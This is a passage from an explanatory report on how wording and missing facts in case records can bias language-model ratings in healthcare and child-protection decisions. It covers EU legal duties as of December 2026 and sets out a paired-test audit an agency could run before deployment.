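Differences in how complete records are can be larger. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 patients in two health systems, in Utah and New York. The systems were preparing to use a conventional program that searches records for patients who may need genetic testing because relatives have had cancer. The program can't identify patients whose records lack a family history. The table shows the percentage of patients whose records contained information about family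 cancer history.

| Patients | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 34 |
| Black | 17 | 24 |
| English-speaking | 40 | 31 |
| Spanish-speaking | 18 | 15 |
| Women | 43 | 35 |
| Men | 31 | 23 |

Some of these gaps could reflect real differences in how many relatives had cancer, but the pattern was the same among patients who had had cancer and those who had not. In Utah, White patients were also more likely to have any family history in their records (71%, compared with 54% of Black patients). Even existing entries were often of little use to the program. Entries about cancer in Utah specified which relative had it 17.4% of the time for White patients and 9.5% for Black patients.

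Differences between workers are harder to measure because each worker sees different people. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) give an example in *The Accuracy Trap* of how these differences could affect a score. They used the Llama model from the Canadian child protection study to label 37,201 notes about 583 families in Toronto. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that the model did not label as progress.

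The average score was 0.443 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for those served by outer-district teams. The researchers treat this gap as a sign of social and economic differences between the areas. But the score depends on what workers choose to write down, so families would also score higher if their team documented progress less thoroughly. The data can't separate the two explanations.

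### From doubting phrases to a gap in referrals

In an invented example, a model decides which patients to refer to a specialist. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with the same illnesses in both groups. Phrases expressing doubt appear in the notes of 10% of patients in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups, the model refers 40% of patients whose notes contain such a phrase and 60% of those whose notes don't.

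| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a doubting phrase | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, referred | 540 | 420 |
| Patients with a doubting phrase | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, referred | 40 | 120 |
| Total referred | 580 (58%) | 540 (54%) |

The result is a gap of 4 percentage points, although the model applies the same rule to everyone. A paired test that changed only the patient's stated group would find no difference at all. In general,

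$$\text{gap} = (q_B - q_A) \times e = (0.30 - 0.10) \times 20 = 4 \text{ points}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of notes with the phrase and $e$ is the number of points by which it lowers the referral rate. If several features differ between the groups, their contributions roughly add up, as long as one feature doesn't change the effect of another.

The shares in this example are far higher than in Beach and colleagues' data, where the counts work out to about 0.7% of White patients' notes and 1.1% of Black patients' notes. At those rates, and with the same 20-point effect, a model that read one note per patient would produce a gap of less than 0.1 points.

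A model that reads a patient's whole record is more likely to see such a phrase. There were about 61 doubting notes per 1,000 White patients and 106 per 1,000 Black patients. If each of these notes belonged to a different patient, the gap would be 0.9 points. Beach and colleagues say their terms capture only a small part of the doubt in notes, because they left out subtler signs such as quotation marks around a patient's words. Still, the gap from these terms alone is probably well below 4 points.

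Missing facts could have a larger effect. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 patients, both White and Black, have a family history that calls for genetic testing, and that staff have recorded it at the Utah rates in the table above. A program searching the records could find at most 21 of the 50 White patients and 9 of the 50 Black patients.

### One-sided shifts and random flips

Now suppose that doubting phrases have no effect, but the model reverses 10% of its decisions at random. Without these reversals, it would correctly refer 600 patients in each group. With them, it refuses 60 of those patients a referral and refers 40 others who don't need one, so both groups get the same number of referrals, 580.

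Random flips still do harm, because 60 patients in each group lost a referral they needed. In the first example, group B lost 60 referrals because of the doubting phrases, while group A lost only 20. An agency that compared only the groups' referral rates would miss the random errors, and one that looked only at the overall flip rate could miss the disadvantage to group B.

Random errors tend to even out when a person's case comes up repeatedly, but a phrase that casts doubt on a patient can keep affecting decisions because it stays in the record and staff may copy it into later notes. Suppose the chance that a model doesn't refer a patient is 40% at each assessment without the phrase and 60% with it. If the model assesses the patient three times and the decisions are independent, the chance of never getting a referral is 6% (0.4³) without the phrase and 22% (0.6³) with it.

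Flips in a model's judgement affect two groups equally only if they are equally common in both. A record with many gaps may leave a case closer to the borderline, where flips are most frequent. People with poorly documented cases could then receive more mistaken high-risk and mistaken low-risk judgements.

Moon and colleagues argue that noise can even protect a group that a ranking puts at a disadvantage. In their model, two groups' underlying scores differ by $\Delta$ on average, and an agency helps only people whose observed score is above a threshold $t$. The precision $\rho$ runs from 0, where the observed score is pure noise, to 1, where it contains none. When help is very scarce, the ratio between the groups' chances of getting it grows as

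$$D \propto e^{t\rho\Delta}$$

Suppose the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the lower group's average, a ranking without noise selects 6.7% of the higher group and 2.3% of the lower one, a ratio of 2.9. Halving the precision reduces the percentage selected from the higher group to 4.0% and the ratio to 1.8. If the threshold is instead at the lower group's average, the ranking without noise selects 69% and 50%, a ratio of 1.4. Selecting fewer people therefore raises the ratio, although it reduces the gap from 19 percentage points to 4.

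Whether the higher ratio is unfair depends on why the scores differ. If one group does have greater needs, a precise ranking directs help to the right people, and noise misdirects some of it. If the difference comes from how workers write their notes, a model that reads the notes more precisely will widen an unjustified gap. Even then, adding noise would be a poor remedy, because it would also deny help to some people whose records correctly show that they need it most.

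### Three objections

**Wording can carry real information.** A clinician who writes that a patient "claims" to take his tablets may have seen a full bottle. Beach and colleagues accept that doubt is sometimes justified and don't conclude that any particular clinician who expresses it is biased. Adjusting for addiction, mental illness, department and type of clinician reduced the excess odds for Black patients from 46% to 29%, so these factors explain part of the difference. The records don't show who was telling the truth, so they can't show how much of the remaining doubt was warranted.

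But even an informative word can be weaker evidence about one group than about another. Suppose that each group has 1,000 patients, that 50 of them give an unreliable account, and that clinicians doubt all 50. Clinicians also doubt 50 reliable patients in group A and 250 in group B, so they doubt 10% of group A and 30% of group B, as in the earlier example. The doubt is justified for half of the doubted patients in group A but only a sixth in group B. A model that reacts equally to "claims" in both groups gives the word too much weight in group B.

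Recording the observation behind a doubt, such as a full bottle of tablets, would help because the observation means the same whoever the patient is. Beach and colleagues suggest replacing "poor historian" with a specific statement, for example that the patient is uncertain of some details. They also cite suggestions that clinicians use the term when they themselves have failed to take a good history.

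**Human readers are also swayed.** Stigmatising notes influenced the doctors in the 2018 experiment too, so a model with the same weakness may be no worse than current practice. That is a good reason to compare a model with the people who now do the job rather than with an ideal reader, but matching them doesn't make the model's judgements fair. Human readers may react differently to the same phrase, whereas a single model can lower its rating by much the same amount in every case across a service where the phrase appears. A doctor who sees a low rating beside a doubting phrase may also take them for two separate warnings, even though the phrase caused the rating.

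An advantage of using a model is that an agency can run it on thousands of paired cases and replace it if it does badly, which is hardly possible with a hospital's staff.

**A model can be consistent and still be wrong.** GPT-4.1 was stable in the car accident case but wrong half the time. Even a model that reads every record perfectly can't use a family history that nobody wrote down. Tests of wording therefore need accompanying checks on whether the ratings are right and the records are complete.

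### Whether human review corrects the slant

Many agencies leave the final decision to a person. How much this helps depends on what that person knows that the model doesn't.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American child protection service. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be placed in foster care within two years. A statistical formula calculated the score from past child welfare records. The teams were free to disregard the score, but they used it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

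Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, without raising the overall rate of investigations. The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm. The differences in harm between groups roughly halved, but this result was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

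This is strong evidence that people with an algorithm can do better than people without one. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the score would have alone. They attribute this partly to information the score left out, such as the current allegation, and partly to the group discussion. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score drew attention to changes in a family's circumstances.

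Someone who reviews a language model's rating is often in a weaker position. A reviewer who reads the same note as the model may be unable to tell from it that a doubt was unfounded or that a fact is missing. The tool in the trial was not a language model reading case notes, so the trial can't show whether social workers would correct for slanted wording. Other evidence is less favourable. In the offender assessments, people moved away from a correct score after reading unflattering details, and physicians missed most of the omissions in AI-drafted messages.

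Partial correction would leave much of the gap. If reviewers in the invented example restored a quarter of the referrals lost to doubting phrases, group A would lose 15 instead of 20 and group B 45 instead of 60. The gap would fall from 4 points to 3. Reviewers could do more if they had a source of information other than the note. For example, they could phone the patient whenever a low rating depends on a doubted statement or a missing fact.

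### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. These include systems that decide on public benefits, score creditworthiness, triage emergency patients or assess the risk that someone will reoffend (Annex III), and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately restricts automated decisions about people. The table summarises the duties that matter most for case records.

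| Subject | Requirement | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Developers must use relevant and representative data that are as complete and free of errors as possible. Agencies must ensure that input under their control is relevant and representative. | No |
| Robustness | Systems must perform consistently and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. | No |
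| Human oversight | Trained staff must be able to understand, disregard and override the output. | No |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies must assess risks to people's rights before first use. | No |
| Explanation | People can ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. | Unclear |
| Staff knowledge | Developers and agencies must support their staff's understanding of AI. | Yes |
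| Fully automated decisions | The GDPR allows these only in limited cases if they have serious effects, and people can usually demand human intervention. | Yes |

The duties on data quality, robustness, oversight and impact assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that starts using a system in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before these duties apply.

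Technical guidance is also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the planned official standards, on quality management, had been published. Kowalski (2026) wrote in August that the guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still a draft. The Act itself sets no maximum for the flip rate or the gap between groups.

Even when the data rules apply, they will cover case records only loosely. The requirement that data be as complete as possible applies to the data used to train and test a system. The Act requires the records that an agency later feeds into the system to be relevant and representative, but this doesn't guarantee that any one person's file is complete.

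Article 86 of the Act contains the right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the agency, not the developer, owes the explanation, and that the right covers decisions in which a person took part. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates, and the date for Article 86 was 2 August 2026. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it yet. An explanation may also leave out the influence of wording, since neither the judges nor GPT-4o mentioned sympathy in the war-crimes appeal.

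The GDPR's rules on automated decisions can apply even when a person is involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. The rules may therefore still apply when a caseworker routinely confirms a model's ratings.

The GDPR also gives people the right to have wrong information corrected and incomplete information completed, for example by adding a statement. This is probably the most direct legal remedy for a poor case record, but it only helps people who know what their record contains. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on changes to the GDPR (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The EU institutions must now negotiate with each other, so the existing rules still apply (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating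 stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Equality law fits the fairness argument more closely than either set of rules. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers areas such as healthcare, education and housing, prohibits indirect discrimination. This occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification, even if nobody used race in the decision. A person who complains still needs evidence of the disadvantage, which is hard to get if the agency has never measured it.

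The 2026 amendments make such measurements easier. Agencies may now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The provision does not require agencies that use AI systems to look for bias.

### A paired-test audit before use

An agency could start by taking a random sample of its own records from each group and each office, counting the phrases that express doubt and checking whether the most important facts are present. To find facts that nobody recorded, a second worker could interview some of the people again, with an interpreter where necessary, and compare their answers with their files.

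Some agencies won't have the data for a comparison by group. *Insights into measuring health disparities using electronic health records* found that, among 25 American health systems, one lacked usable data on race or ethnicity for 19.5% of patients and another lacked it for all patients. An agency without this data could still compare offices, or compare people who need an interpreter with those who don't.

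Next, the agency would write several versions of a few hundred typical cases. It should use invented or anonymised cases where possible, to protect privacy and respect the limits on sensitive data.

| Version | Difference from the original | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | None | Gives the same rating, apart from run-to-run variation |
| Paraphrase | Neutral rewording of similar length | Gives the same rating |
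| Doubt | Doubting phrases from the agency's own files, with the same facts | Gives the same rating |
| Gap | One relevant fact removed | Asks for the fact or reports that it is missing |
| Positive control | One fact changed just enough to move the case up a category | Raises the rating |

Experienced staff who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm that the doubting and neutral versions warrant the same decision. Each person should see only one version of a case. The agency should then run every version several times through the complete system, including any software that summarises the files, with the settings it will use in practice.

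The agency must also decide in advance how large a gap between groups it will accept. Suppose the limit is 1 percentage point, and doubting phrases appear in 10% of one group's notes and 30% of the other's. By the formula for the gap, the agency stays within its limit only if the phrases shift the share of referrals by at most 1/0.2, or 5 percentage points.

The number of cases determines how precisely the audit can measure that shift. With one run per version, the 95% margin of error for the decision drift $\Delta$ is about

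$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{FR - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

where $FR$ is the flip rate and $n$ the number of cases. With a flip rate of 10% and little drift, the margin is about 6 points for 100 cases and 3 points for 400. If 400 cases show no drift, the true shift is probably below 5 points and the system passes this part of the audit. If they show a drift of 3 points, the true shift could be about 6, and the agency needs more cases before it can decide. It should also inspect the flips in excess of run-to-run variation, which drift can miss.

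A system that passes testing could still lead to unfair decisions once staff use it. The agency could randomly give caseworkers either the doubting or the neutral version of a case, with or without the model's rating, and compare their final decisions. This would show whether caseworkers reduce the effect of the wording, leave it unchanged or add to it.

Finally, the agency could run the system on real cases for a few months without showing anyone its ratings, then compare the ratings with what happened to the people. Hospital admissions or independent assessments are better measures of this than the agency's own past decisions, which may contain the same slant. The agency should keep the test cases and run them again whenever the supplier changes the model or staff start using a new note template or AI scribe.
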